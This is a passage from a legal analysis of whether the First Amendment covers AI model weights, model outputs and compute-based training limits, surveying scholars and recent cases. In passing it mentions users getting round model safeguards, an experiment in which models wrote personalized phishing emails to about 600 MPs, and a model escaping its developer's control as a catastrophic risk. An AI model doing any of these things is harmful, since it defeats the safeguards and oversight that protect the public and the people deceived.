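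Scholars and advocates disagree about whether a rule on model weights raises a First Amendment question at all (the issue of coverage) and, if it does, how strict a test a court should apply. A court could find that the First Amendment covers such a rule and still uphold it.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. For example, an economist might fit a model that predicts an apartment's price from its size, using two weights: a base price of $50,000 and $300 for each square foot. Anyone can read the second number as a statement about the housing market, and the economist who publishes it in a journal is plainly speaking. A large language model also makes predictions by multiplying and adding, but it has billions of weights, and each takes part in so many calculations that it means almost nothing alone. Running the model also requires a separate program, the inference code, which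 loads the weights and does the arithmetic.

### The case against coverage

In the 2024 Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, legal scholars Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue that model weights fail both parts of the Spence test for expressive conduct. First, they say, nobody designs weights to convey a particular message, because machine learning creates them and no person writes them. Second, in their view, nobody who looked at the weights would be likely to understand a message, because people can't read them. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin explaining the inside of a medium-sized model.

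Rozenshtein had earlier printed the source code of a toy model next to a list of weights. Someone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can learn nothing from reading the weights. He treats code as speech only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He accepts that this is a spectrum, but places weights well toward the non-speech end because people share them mainly for machines to run.

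Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers a model's training and inference algorithms, which engineers write in a readable language and discuss with each other, but not its weights. The project's page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), presents the analysis as a starting point for future work because the topic lay outside the supervising team's expertise.

In a conference presentation in April 2026, Trevino and Nikolich likewise concluded that distributing weights is conduct, since people do not use them as a medium of communication. They added that security researchers describe weights as valuable operational assets that thieves may target. That is a good reason to guard weights, but it has little bearing on whether they are speech, since an unreleased film is also valuable and easy to copy, and films are speech.

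| | Source code | Object code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A programmer | A compiler, translating what a programmer wrote | A training algorithm, using data and goals that people chose |
| Who can read it | Trained programmers | A few experts, with effort | Nobody directly; researchers can analyze parts of a model with software |
| What researchers use it to say | How a method works, precisely enough for others to test | Usually little; sometimes what a program really does | Rarely an idea stated in the numbers; often evidence for a claim about a model |

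Weights differ in origin from object code, to which Mark and Scher compare them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a paper on copyright, points out that object code is derived from a program a person wrote and so still reflects that person's authorship. Weights are not derived from a human-written original. The paper sets aside the First Amendment, which it notes may require a different degree of human control than copyright does. Still, because of the difference in origin, a court could follow *Corley*, which covered object code that programmers share with each other, and refuse to cover weights.

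### Whether unreadability settles the matter

Model weights can't be excluded from First Amendment protection just because people can't read them. The First Amendment covers an encrypted letter, which looks like random characters to anyone without the key, and a music file, which is a long string of numbers that only a machine can turn into sound. The Second Circuit wrote in *Corley* that a novel in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English.

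Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, builds on this point in the fullest case for protection, *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). Paradis observes that nearly all electronic speech needs a machine to decode it. Courts also protect instrumental music, which has no literal meaning.

But someone composed the letter and the song before a machine encoded them, and decoding recovers the same work. Apart from passages memorized from its training texts, a model's output is new text that nobody composed in advance. Paradis concedes that a language model abstracts its source material far more than ordinary compression does, but he sees no reason in existing doctrine why that should matter. A plausible reason is that the First Amendment protects the letter and the music file because they carry what one person is communicating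 to another. On that view, the lack of an author weakens the case for protecting weights more than the lack of a reader does.

The claim that weights convey no particular message is the weakest part of the argument that the First Amendment doesn't cover them. *Hurley* loosened the requirement of a particular message even for conduct, and books and films never have to meet it. Salib and his co-authors therefore need to show first that sharing weights is conduct, and for that they have to rely on their points about writing and reading.

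Progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, weakens the premise that nobody can read weights. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity inside the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. But progress has been partial. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that the field still largely does not understand how models work inside.

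Even if researchers could fully interpret model weights, not every set of weights would be speech. People can learn from something that nobody created to communicate, as geologists do when they read a landscape's history in its rocks. Interpretability matters more because it lets researchers edit weights to express an idea. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues worked out where a GPT model stored certain facts, then changed selected weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A researcher who publishes a file edited in this way is using it to make a point about how models store facts, and colleagues can test that point by running the file. That researcher has a much better claim to First Amendment coverage than a company that posts weights it has never tried to interpret.

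### Weights as information

In March 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital civil liberties group, and Mozilla led a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary about open models, whose weights anyone can download. The signatories wrote that courts "may find" both that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment and that the government has not justified restricting scientific speech. The R Street Institute's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024) reproduces the letter.

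Two days later, CDT (2024) went further in its own comment to the department, saying that weights are arguably *more* expressive than encryption software because users can run them to produce a vast range of text. It compared weights to a complex database that records patterns in an enormous amount of human language or imagery. It conceded that weights are not code and that people cannot understand them directly, which might distinguish them from the programs in the encryption cases.

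Paradis also classifies weights as data. Computer scientists distinguish the instructions a machine executes from the data those instructions operate on, and in a language model the inference code supplies the instructions. He would therefore give algorithms the weaker protection that courts give to instructions, and give weights the strongest protection because weights encode a body of human speech. Mark and Scher instead rank algorithms above weights, because they consider what engineers say to each other rather than what the file contains.

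The best precedent for treating data as speech is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont pharmacies sold records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Data companies analyzed the records and supplied reports to drug manufacturers, whose sales staff used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Researchers and many others could still obtain them.

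Vermont defended the law as a regulation of a commodity. Three years earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld a similar New Hampshire law by treating information as a product like beef jerky. The Supreme Court ruled against Vermont 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" under the First Amendment, and that much of the speech that advances human knowledge starts with facts.

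If a table of prescription records is speech even though computers compiled it and hardly anyone reads it row by row, a table of learned model weights might be speech too. Their uses are also similar, since sales staff used the records to decide what to tell doctors, and people run weights to produce text for others to read.

*Sorrell* helps developers less than Kennedy's sentence suggests, however. Vermont had asked for an exception to the rule that information is speech, and the Court found no need to consider it. The law singled out marketing and the companies that did it, and Kennedy wrote that the case would come out the same way even if the records were a mere commodity. Judge Krause read *Sorrell* narrowly for this reason in the 3D-printed gun case. A rule that covered all weights above some level of danger, whoever shared them and for whatever purpose, would not single out a purpose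 or a group of speakers as Vermont's law did.

Prescription records also state facts that a person can understand, such as how often a doctor prescribed a particular drug. Weights contain information about their training data, but it can be extracted only by computation. Rozenshtein accepts that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of that data, and that the raw output of a seismograph is just as unreadable. He replies that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. That fairly describes most downloads, but some scientists do use weights as data.

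### Developers' choices in training

Developers choose the texts a model learns from, how much each source counts, and which answers to reward. Paradis regards these choices as editorial judgment. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different results from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, and copyright law protects a compiler's selection and arrangement even when the compiler wrote none of the material. He relies most on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when a social media company uses algorithms to curate it.

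The comparison with photography partly answers the claim that no person writes a model's weights. The law treats photographs as the photographer's work because of choices about pose, framing and light, even though the photographer does not place each grain or pixel. But a photographer can see what the picture shows before publishing it, while a developer can test a model on many questions and still can't foresee most of what it will say.

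*Moody* fits weights imperfectly as well. People who open a social media feed see the posts that the company selected, but someone who downloads weights does not see the training texts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned in a separate opinion that technology may weaken the connection between a company's conduct and the human choices that the First Amendment protects.

*Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) uses Barrett's warning to identify the part of training with the best claim to protection. Some developers train their models using long documents about the values the models should have. Anthropic's document almost entirely forbids its Claude models to tell white lies, while OpenAI's allows some. McMullan and Frazier conclude that the value-laden parts of these documents are protected expression, because identifiable people write them and the public reads them. They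 place the expressive interest with the human authors, "whatever statistical use the training process later makes of the text." That reasoning protects the document, and a developer would need a further argument to extend the protection to the model's weights.

The argument from developers' choices has already reached a court. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic sued. FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which five advocacy and industry groups filed in support of the company, argues that Anthropic's choices about Claude's safeguards and output are expressive. A judge could rule for Anthropic without deciding whether weights are speech, because the groups also argue that the government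 was retaliating for the company's public statements, which are speech on anyone's view.

### Scientists and other recipients

Researchers often publish weights so that others can check their work. In 2023 the nonprofit research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 language models, to let scientists study how models change as they learn. The release included 154 versions of each model, saved at different points in training. A paper can describe such changes, but colleagues need the weights to test the description, just as Bernstein's colleagues needed his program.

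EleutherAI could easily plead the facts Krause's test in the Third Circuit requires. A company that posts weights so that businesses can run a cheap chatbot would struggle to do so. The First Amendment could therefore cover the same kind of file in one case and not in another.

The joint letter's signatories rely too heavily on the encryption cases when they say that courts "previously held" the government had not justified its controls. CDT's comment makes the same mistake in saying that the *Junger* court found the justification inadequate. Neither *Junger* nor *Bernstein* left a standing ruling on that point. The comparison with open-source software also has limits. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, recalls how open-source pioneers let developers everywhere study, modify and improve software. Developers can modify weights by training them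 further, but they can't study them by reading them.

CDT's other argument is based on the right to receive information and ideas, which the Supreme Court has recognized. Under this argument, people who want to run a model may have a claim even if nobody counts as its speaker. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), one of the decisions CDT cites, shows how limited that right can be. The Court acknowledged American professors' interest in hearing Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, in person, but still let the government refuse him a visa.

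Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument. He writes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though he thinks its object code is not protected in itself. For the same reason, he says, a limit on weights that stopped people from using a model might violate their rights. But he argues that most people use models through a company's servers and do not need the weights. That is true of ordinary users but not of the researchers behind Pythia, or of outside auditors who want to examine a model's internal activity or retrain it.

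In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). EFF responded that limits on access to AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old limits on encryption. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company argued the government had exceeded its powers under the export statutes. A judge could accept that argument without ruling on the First Amendment.

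Legislatures and agencies can also protect publication where the Constitution might not. Federal export rules already exempt published software. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review's blog on executive power, this exemption codifies First Amendment values.

### How strong the protection would be

If a court decides that the First Amendment covers weights, at least when a scientist publishes them, Salib and his co-authors would apply intermediate scrutiny to a safety rule, because the rule restricts weights for what they enable rather than what they express. Rozenshtein applies the same test when someone releases weights to protest AI regulation.

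Paradis would apply strict scrutiny because he considers weights pure speech. He compares limits on a model's size to limits on an image's resolution. That comparison does not justify strict scrutiny, which courts usually reserve for content-based laws. Music is also pure speech, but in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to New York City's control of concert volume in Central Park and upheld it.

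A better argument for strict scrutiny is that a language model's main function is to produce language. If a state restricts weights because the model can produce instructions for making a virus more dangerous, the rule seems to depend on the content of the model's output. Encryption software, by contrast, scrambles any message, so officials can object to the scrambling regardless of what the message says. Mark and Scher acknowledge the problem by comparing models with skyscrapers. They write that a building's fire exits can be separated from its artistic features, but that critics might say a language model's function cannot be separated from its expression.

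The Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups. The ban mostly covered conduct, but the plaintiffs wanted to give such groups training and advice. Since the ban applied to the plaintiffs because of what they would communicate, the Court used a stricter test than the one in *O'Brien*, but it still upheld the ban.

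How far that reasoning extends to weights depends on which danger the legislature is targeting. A model that breaks into a computer network on its own can do harm without communicating anything to anyone, so a rule aimed at that ability resembles regulation of a tool. A rule aimed at political opinions would face serious First Amendment problems whether or not courts classify weights as speech. Salib and his co-authors argue that weights are not generally speech, but they agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems from criticizing the government.

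## Whether model outputs are protected speech

A rule that a language model must not explain how to make a nerve agent limits what the model can do, but a lawyer could equally describe it as a restriction on speech. If a court accepts that description and treats the model's outputs as protected speech, the rule looks content-based, because it forbids instructions for making a poison but permits instructions for making harmless products. Strict scrutiny would then normally apply.

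Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) explains why safety law can't easily avoid regulating outputs. Nobody can tell whether a model is safe by inspecting its weights, and no rule about training data can guarantee a safe result. Regulators therefore have to examine what a trained model produces and attach legal consequences to that. Salib also wants a margin of error, because users regularly find prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He would have the law react when a model helps with tear gas or rat poison, which are far less deadly than the nerve agent VX. That margin would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny, because a challenger can always point to a narrower rule that covers only VX.

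California, New York and Illinois don't forbid any particular output, but a state that enforced a developer's own safety framework could face this objection too.

### Three routes to protection

Under current law an AI system has no constitutional rights, so any protection for its outputs must come from someone else's rights. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) considers three possible holders of those rights: the company that made the model, the user who wants to say something with its help, and the user who wants to read its answer.

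An AI company's claim that the First Amendment protects its model's outputs rests on its choices in training, which resemble a publisher's choices in hiring reporters and setting newsroom procedures to print reliable news. Volokh and colleagues are cautious about this argument. Hiring and firing also influence what a company says, and presumably the First Amendment doesn't protect all of those decisions. Nobody at the company has written or even seen most of the model's answers.

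Users have a claim as speakers because they use models to draft, edit and research. Several federal appeals courts protect the right to record police officers in public, because a recording lets people tell others what happened. On this view, a model is a tool for speaking, like a camera.

The three scholars think the reader has the strongest claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The sender was a foreign government, and the Court relied on the recipient's rights. Readers likewise have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, even though he is dead and cannot assert rights of his own. If protection depends on a text's value to its reader, a state could not ban model outputs that criticize the government or discuss abortion, even if no human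 wrote them.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), published by the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, makes the most forceful recent case for protection. It relies on the reader's right to receive speech and on the company's editorial control. Barthold anticipates the objection that people may only receive what is left after the state regulates the source. He answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court reversed a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who is liable for every book on the shelves will stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold argues that an AI company under a vague legal duty would cut back its model's answers for the same reason.

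Barthold goes further than Volokh and colleagues on editorial control. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google, which then changed the system, and Barthold infers that everyone understood the images as expressing choices Google controlled. The episode shows that a developer can steer the general tendency of a model's outputs. It is weaker evidence that the developer is saying something through each output, since Google apparently had not intended those pictures.

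### Salib's argument that nobody is communicating

Salib, who also advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that a model's output is not a message from anyone with First Amendment rights. He starts with video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be speech. In *Papers, Please*, the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state, and the designer meant the whole game to convey something about the banality of evil. Developers of language models instead want a system that can say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers presumably have no message on that subject. Anthropic's Claude could name Paul as its favorite Beatle even if everyone who built it preferred George, and nobody would consider that a malfunction.

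Salib argues that training a model to be polite and harmless does not make its outputs the developer's own speech. A mother may teach her child to be kind, but when the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer," the mother is not expressing her own affection for Jennifer.

Salib treats users as the other party to a conversation with the model. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. He argues that the mistake was not his because the poem was not his speech. A user who likes an output and posts it adopts it as speech, but a limit on what the model may generate leaves people free to publish whatever they already have. Salib makes an exception for users who ask a model to repeat a text word for word, and suggests that safety laws could exempt that use.

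He argues that a company can't be the missing speaker, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of its owners, employees and customers. If none of them is speaking through an output, the company isn't either. This argument directly challenges *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), which gives the Court's long protection of corporate speech as a reason for covering AI-generated content.

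Barthold replies that the First Amendment has never required so much intention. The organizers of the Boston parade in *Hurley* kept their protection even though they let all sorts of groups march without editing them into one theme. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land. As long as a human made a choice somewhere in the process, Barthold would ask only whether the end product is expressive. He adds that judges would struggle to measure how much choice is enough, since a newspaper editor may run an article on a hunch or as a favor.

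The Pollock comparison has the same weakness as the photography comparison, since Pollock could see the finished canvas before he decided to exhibit it. A developer's claim is therefore most plausible for features it deliberately gave the model, such as its tone, its values and the requests it refuses. Salib concedes that fine-tuning a model might be expressive. The claim is far less plausible for a nerve agent recipe, because developers train their models to withhold it, and Barthold cites refusals to help build illegal weapons as an example of editorial judgment. A company could still object that it, not the state, should decide what its model withholds, but it could hardly say that the recipe was its message.

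### How much a reader's right is worth

The reader's claim still stands because it does not require a speaker. Mark objects that it does. He argues that reading an output does not turn it into speech, just as hearing a tree fall does not turn the crash into speech. But unlike a falling tree, a model's explanation of a tax law offers ideas to accept or reject. Salib takes the opposite view from Mark. He calls outputs "extremely speechlike" and compares them with the words of a foreigner abroad, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans may want to hear.

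Salib argues instead that the right to hear such a speaker is weak. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, in which the Court let the government keep out the Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited, and on *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which upheld California's ban on face-to-face interviews between journalists and prisoners they had chosen. The Court did not require a compelling interest or narrow tailoring in either case. Salib concludes that a genuine and legitimate reason is enough to limit outputs, and preventing a chemical attack is plainly such a reason.

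According to Salib, the law professor Cass Sunstein thinks *Mandel* is really about the government's special power over immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case about a foreigner with alleged communist ties. Bridges was a union organizer already living in the United States, so he had speech rights, and the Court refused to let the government deport him. Salib concludes that the speaker's rights explain the different outcomes.

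*Lamont* is a serious problem for Salib's argument. The sender had no more constitutional rights than Mandel, yet the recipient won. Salib treats it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, but the Court described the reply card as a limit on "the addressee's First Amendment rights." *Pell* also gives him less support than he needs, because courts generally defer to prison officials and the prisoners could still write to reporters. Barthold calls *Mandel* "a wash" and leaves it off his list of favorable precedents. A judge who wanted to protect readers would have good authority for stricter review than the minimal review Salib proposes, though no case settles how much stricter.

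Both sides also accept that models are tools for speaking, but they disagree about how much protection models should receive as a result. Volokh and colleagues would protect them as fully as the internet. Salib would apply intermediate scrutiny, citing *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986). The Court upheld a zoning law that singled out adult cinemas by the films they showed, because the city's purpose was to prevent crime. Salib argues that a rule against weapon instructions also refers to content without being aimed at an idea. The analogy is imperfect. Crime near a cinema does not depend on anyone learning from the film, whereas weapon instructions are dangerous because a reader can follow them. *Humanitarian Law Project* is a closer match. In that case, the Court applied a stricter test to a ban on giving terrorist groups training and advice.

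### What judges have said so far

The Supreme Court has not decided whether model outputs are protected speech, but four justices have questioned whether automated choices are expressive. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies remove and rank posts. Justice Barrett joined the majority opinion, which treated that work as expressive, but wrote separately about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and relies on a language model to decide which posts are hateful. "[H]as a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice?" she asked. Justice Alito, writing for himself and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt about algorithms whose decisions their own programmers can't explain. None of the four justices said that such choices are unprotected.

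A trial judge in Florida took up Barrett's question. A teenager had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and the teenager's mother sued Character Technologies, which ran the service. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, comparing its chatbots to characters in video games. Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss it on May 21, 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

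*Garcia v. Character Technologies* left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Judge Conway wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," in a passage that Courthouse News quotes. The company had compared chatbots to games and films, but it needed to show that they are similar in the ways that matter. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage," so the company could raise the argument again with evidence. She also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, as the Free Speech Center at MTSU reports, but that right would help only if the output was speech.

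No higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning before the case settled. FIRE, a free-speech group that filed a brief criticizing the decision, notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant generally can't appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit. Barthold objects that Conway treated a question from Barrett as if it were an answer, and he makes the same complaint about a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on social media feeds. Conway also extended Barrett's question from software that removes what people have written to chatbots, which compose the text themselves.

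### xAI's suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block Colorado's AI Act (SB24-205). The act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems include those used in deciding who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job. Most of the complaint's six constitutional claims concern free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change Grok's training data and standing instructions. Grok would have to "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice, the company said in a passage quoted by The Colorado Sun (2026). It also called the law unconstitutionally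 vague. xAI is separately challenging California's training-data law.

This is the developer's-speech theory, and it doesn't fit Colorado's law well. When a bank uses a model to score loan applicants, it uses the scores to help decide who gets a loan, and laws against discrimination have long applied to such decisions. Even Barthold accepts that a state could ban using a language model for racially discriminatory hiring. xAI's argument is stronger to the extent that the act would make a company change what a general-purpose chatbot tells people about race.

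The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026) reported that this was the first federal intervention in a case against a state AI law. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, explains that the department relied on equal protection, alleging that the act both compels developers to discriminate and lets them do so to promote diversity. The department did not adopt xAI's speech theory.

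Colorado's attorney general agreed the same afternoon not to enforce the act temporarily. Within hours, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico had allowed the intervention, approved the agreement and suspended the deadlines in the case, according to Cole in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. The legislature had already postponed the act from February to June 30 and was preparing to debate changes to it for a third time. The court approved the agreement without ruling on whether developing Grok, or anything Grok writes, is speech.

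### Dangerous capabilities and disfavored opinions

Much of the alarm about regulating outputs concerns censorship of opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein insists on distinguishing between rules that target a viewpoint, rules that target a subject, and content-neutral rules.

A July 2025 federal order shows what a viewpoint rule might look like. It requires the language models that agencies use to avoid "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Barthold thinks this may be lawful because the government is choosing its own tools. If the government imposed the same rule on every model in the country, it would be taking a side in a political argument, and courts almost always strike down laws that do this.

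A ban on working instructions for making a nerve agent is viewpoint-neutral because it applies equally to users who admire chemical weapons and users who want to abolish them. Both can still ask the model about the history, ethics and law of chemical warfare. But the ban restricts speech based on its subject, so a court that regards outputs as fully protected speech would probably still apply strict scrutiny.

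Salib's theory would make the weapons rule easy to defend, but it offers much less support for laws that target opinions. He concedes that *Mandel*, which upheld a law aimed at communists, may have been exceptional in allowing viewpoint discrimination. He therefore suggests that cautious regulators ban all threats rather than only racist ones.

The breadth of the rule also matters. Barthold attacks a New York bill, S7263, that would bar chatbots from giving substantive advice that amounts to unlicensed practice of medicine, law and other professions. He argues that it would stop a model from explaining a statute or surveying treatment options. A safety law that covered "dangerous chemistry" would also be too broad. Salib likewise advises against forbidding outputs about chemistry in general, and would instead target material help with especially dangerous compounds.

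A legislature might try to avoid the problem by regulating capability, for example by requiring a developer to test a model before release and withhold it if it gives working help with a weapon. Testing alone does not reduce what the public can read, because the testers use the model's answers only as measurements. But a developer whose model fails the test can release it only after training it to refuse, which changes what the public can learn from it. Barthold would compare this to censoring readers by putting pressure on a bookseller. Calling the rule a capability standard helps show that its purpose is safety, but it does not remove readers' First Amendment claim.

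### Agents that act

That claim gets much weaker when no one is meant to read the output. An AI agent is a model connected to other software to carry out a task. The model generates a line of text, such as a command to open a file or send a payment. A separate program executes the command and returns the result, and the model generates the next command. This can go on for hours without a person reading any of the text.

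None of the three routes to protection fits such a command well, because it has no human reader, the developer is not presenting it to an audience, and the user wanted to get something done rather than express something. *Corley* supports this view. The Second Circuit held that code can be speech when it conveys information to people, but it upheld the ban on posting the DVD program because the law targeted what the program made a computer do.

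Barthold considers agents that post on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems. He accepts that agents could become so independent that no human exercises editorial control over them, but he claims that people would still have a right to read what the agents write to each other. That is a fair point about conversations, but a right to read would not protect an agent that was breaking into a hospital's network, even if someone wanted to watch. Barthold agrees that states may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity.

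Whether the same text is protected can depend on how it is used. If a model writes code that exploits a software flaw and displays it to a security researcher, the researcher can learn from it and has a claim to receive it. An agent that sends identical code to the target's server has carried out an attack. To carry out an attack, an agent may also need to deceive people. Salib describes an experiment in which language models gathered biographies of some 600 British members of Parliament and generated a personalized email for each, as an attacker might do to deliver malicious software. Because people read such emails, a rule against generating them would raise a speech question that a rule against breaking into the computers would not.

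The three state laws define catastrophic risk to include dangers from both a model's words and its actions. Expert help with a biological weapon usually reaches a person as words. A cyberattack without human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control, consists mainly of actions, which a developer would have much more trouble defending as speech.

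## Compute thresholds and limits on training

A legislature worried about dangerous models may prefer to regulate training, before a model can answer questions or send commands. Training is a computation that conveys nothing to anyone while it runs, but the finished model may write text for millions of readers. No American court appears to have decided whether that later use gives the computation any First Amendment protection.

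The parts of a training run are easier to classify than the run itself. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, but they place hardware outside it. In a training run the hardware executes the algorithm, and the court in *Corley* gave no protection to instructions addressed only to a machine. A developer therefore has to rely on the purpose of the computation. *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, a 2023 opinion essay in Scientific American, contrasts an artist who uses a model expressively, to make a museum installation, with software that only navigates a driverless car.

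### What a threshold measures

Engineers commonly estimate training compute at six operations per parameter for each training token. A parameter here is a weight, and a token is a word or part of a word. To make a prediction, the computer uses two of the six operations, multiplying a number by each weight and adding the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, which accounts for the other four.

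A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is just above the 10^26 line in the three state laws. With 16 trillion tokens the same model would need 9.6 × 10^25 and stay below it. Epoch AI, a research group, also describes a more detailed method that counts the operations in each layer of a model.

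The formula does not depend on the content of the tokens. Processing a trillion tokens of poetry takes as much compute as processing a trillion tokens of chemistry or campaign speeches. A rule based on the amount of compute is therefore content-neutral on its face, unlike a rule against particular outputs. Even if a court decides that the First Amendment covers training, it would normally apply intermediate scrutiny unless the developer can show that the government had a hidden motive or targeted developers unfairly.

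### Paper, ink and recordings

The best precedents for developers protect the materials and early steps that go into speech. Minnesota exempted newspapers from its general sales tax but made publishers pay a special tax on paper and ink. In 1974 it began exempting each publisher's first $100,000 of paper and ink a year, so only 11 publishers, which produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, owed the tax that year. The Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid $608,634, about two-thirds of the total.

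In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on ink and paper for two separate reasons: it singled out the press, and it fell on only a few large papers. The Court did not accuse the legislature of a bad motive and said a challenger need not prove one. It reasoned that a government can threaten a few publishers with a special tax, but has little reason to ruin them with a tax that everyone else must also pay. According to *States forbidden to tax newspapers' ink, paper*, a news report on the decision, Minnesota needed an interest "of compelling importance" that it could not achieve without the special tax. Revenue did not qualify, because the state could have taxed businesses generally.

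In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the Seventh Circuit considered an Illinois law that made it a crime to record a conversation without everyone's consent, even openly and in public. The ACLU of Illinois wanted to record police officers on duty, and the local prosecutor argued that the First Amendment did not protect such recording at all. The court rejected that argument because the right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could forbid people to make one. It described the ban as operating at "the front end of the speech process." It also borrowed an example from the law professor Robert Post, that a law against using a projector without a license would raise a First Amendment question because cinema depends on projectors, even though a projector is not itself speech.

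The Seventh Circuit ordered a preliminary injunction for the ACLU. ABA Journal's *Ill. Eavesdropping Law Can't Be Used to Stop Public Recordings of Cops* quotes the court's conclusion that the statute restricted "far more speech than necessary" to protect privacy. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment *American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2013), the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, so the Seventh Circuit's ruling binds federal trial judges in Illinois. The Seventh Circuit quoted a Ninth Circuit decision on tattoo parlors that refused to separate Picasso from his brushes and canvas. Developers in California could cite that Ninth Circuit decision.

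These cases suggest an argument for protecting training. Large models need computation much as newspapers need paper, so a state that rations computation also limits what developers and users can later say. Developers would also argue that their training choices are editorial, as Barthold does and as Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) do in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute. But a limit on the quantity of computation interferes less with those choices than a rule about training data would, because the developer still picks the texts and values.

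Training is also further from speech than recording is. The ACLU could publish a recording as soon as it had made one, but a training run produces weights, which someone has to run with a prompt before there is anything to read. Customers also use the models to control software or analyze data, whereas a projector has little use except to show pictures.

### The rule from Arcara

The government would rely on the Supreme Court's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), the case about the bookstore that customers used for prostitution. New York's highest court had applied the O'Brien test and ruled for the store, because a court order could have stopped the prostitution without closing the store for a year. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the test does not apply when a law penalizes conduct that expresses nothing. It pointed out that every penalty can affect speech. Someone who has to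 pay damages has less money for political advertisements, and a thief in prison cannot speak in public places. Justice O'Connor, who had written the *Minneapolis Star* opinion, added in a concurrence that arresting a newscaster for a traffic violation does not raise a First Amendment question.

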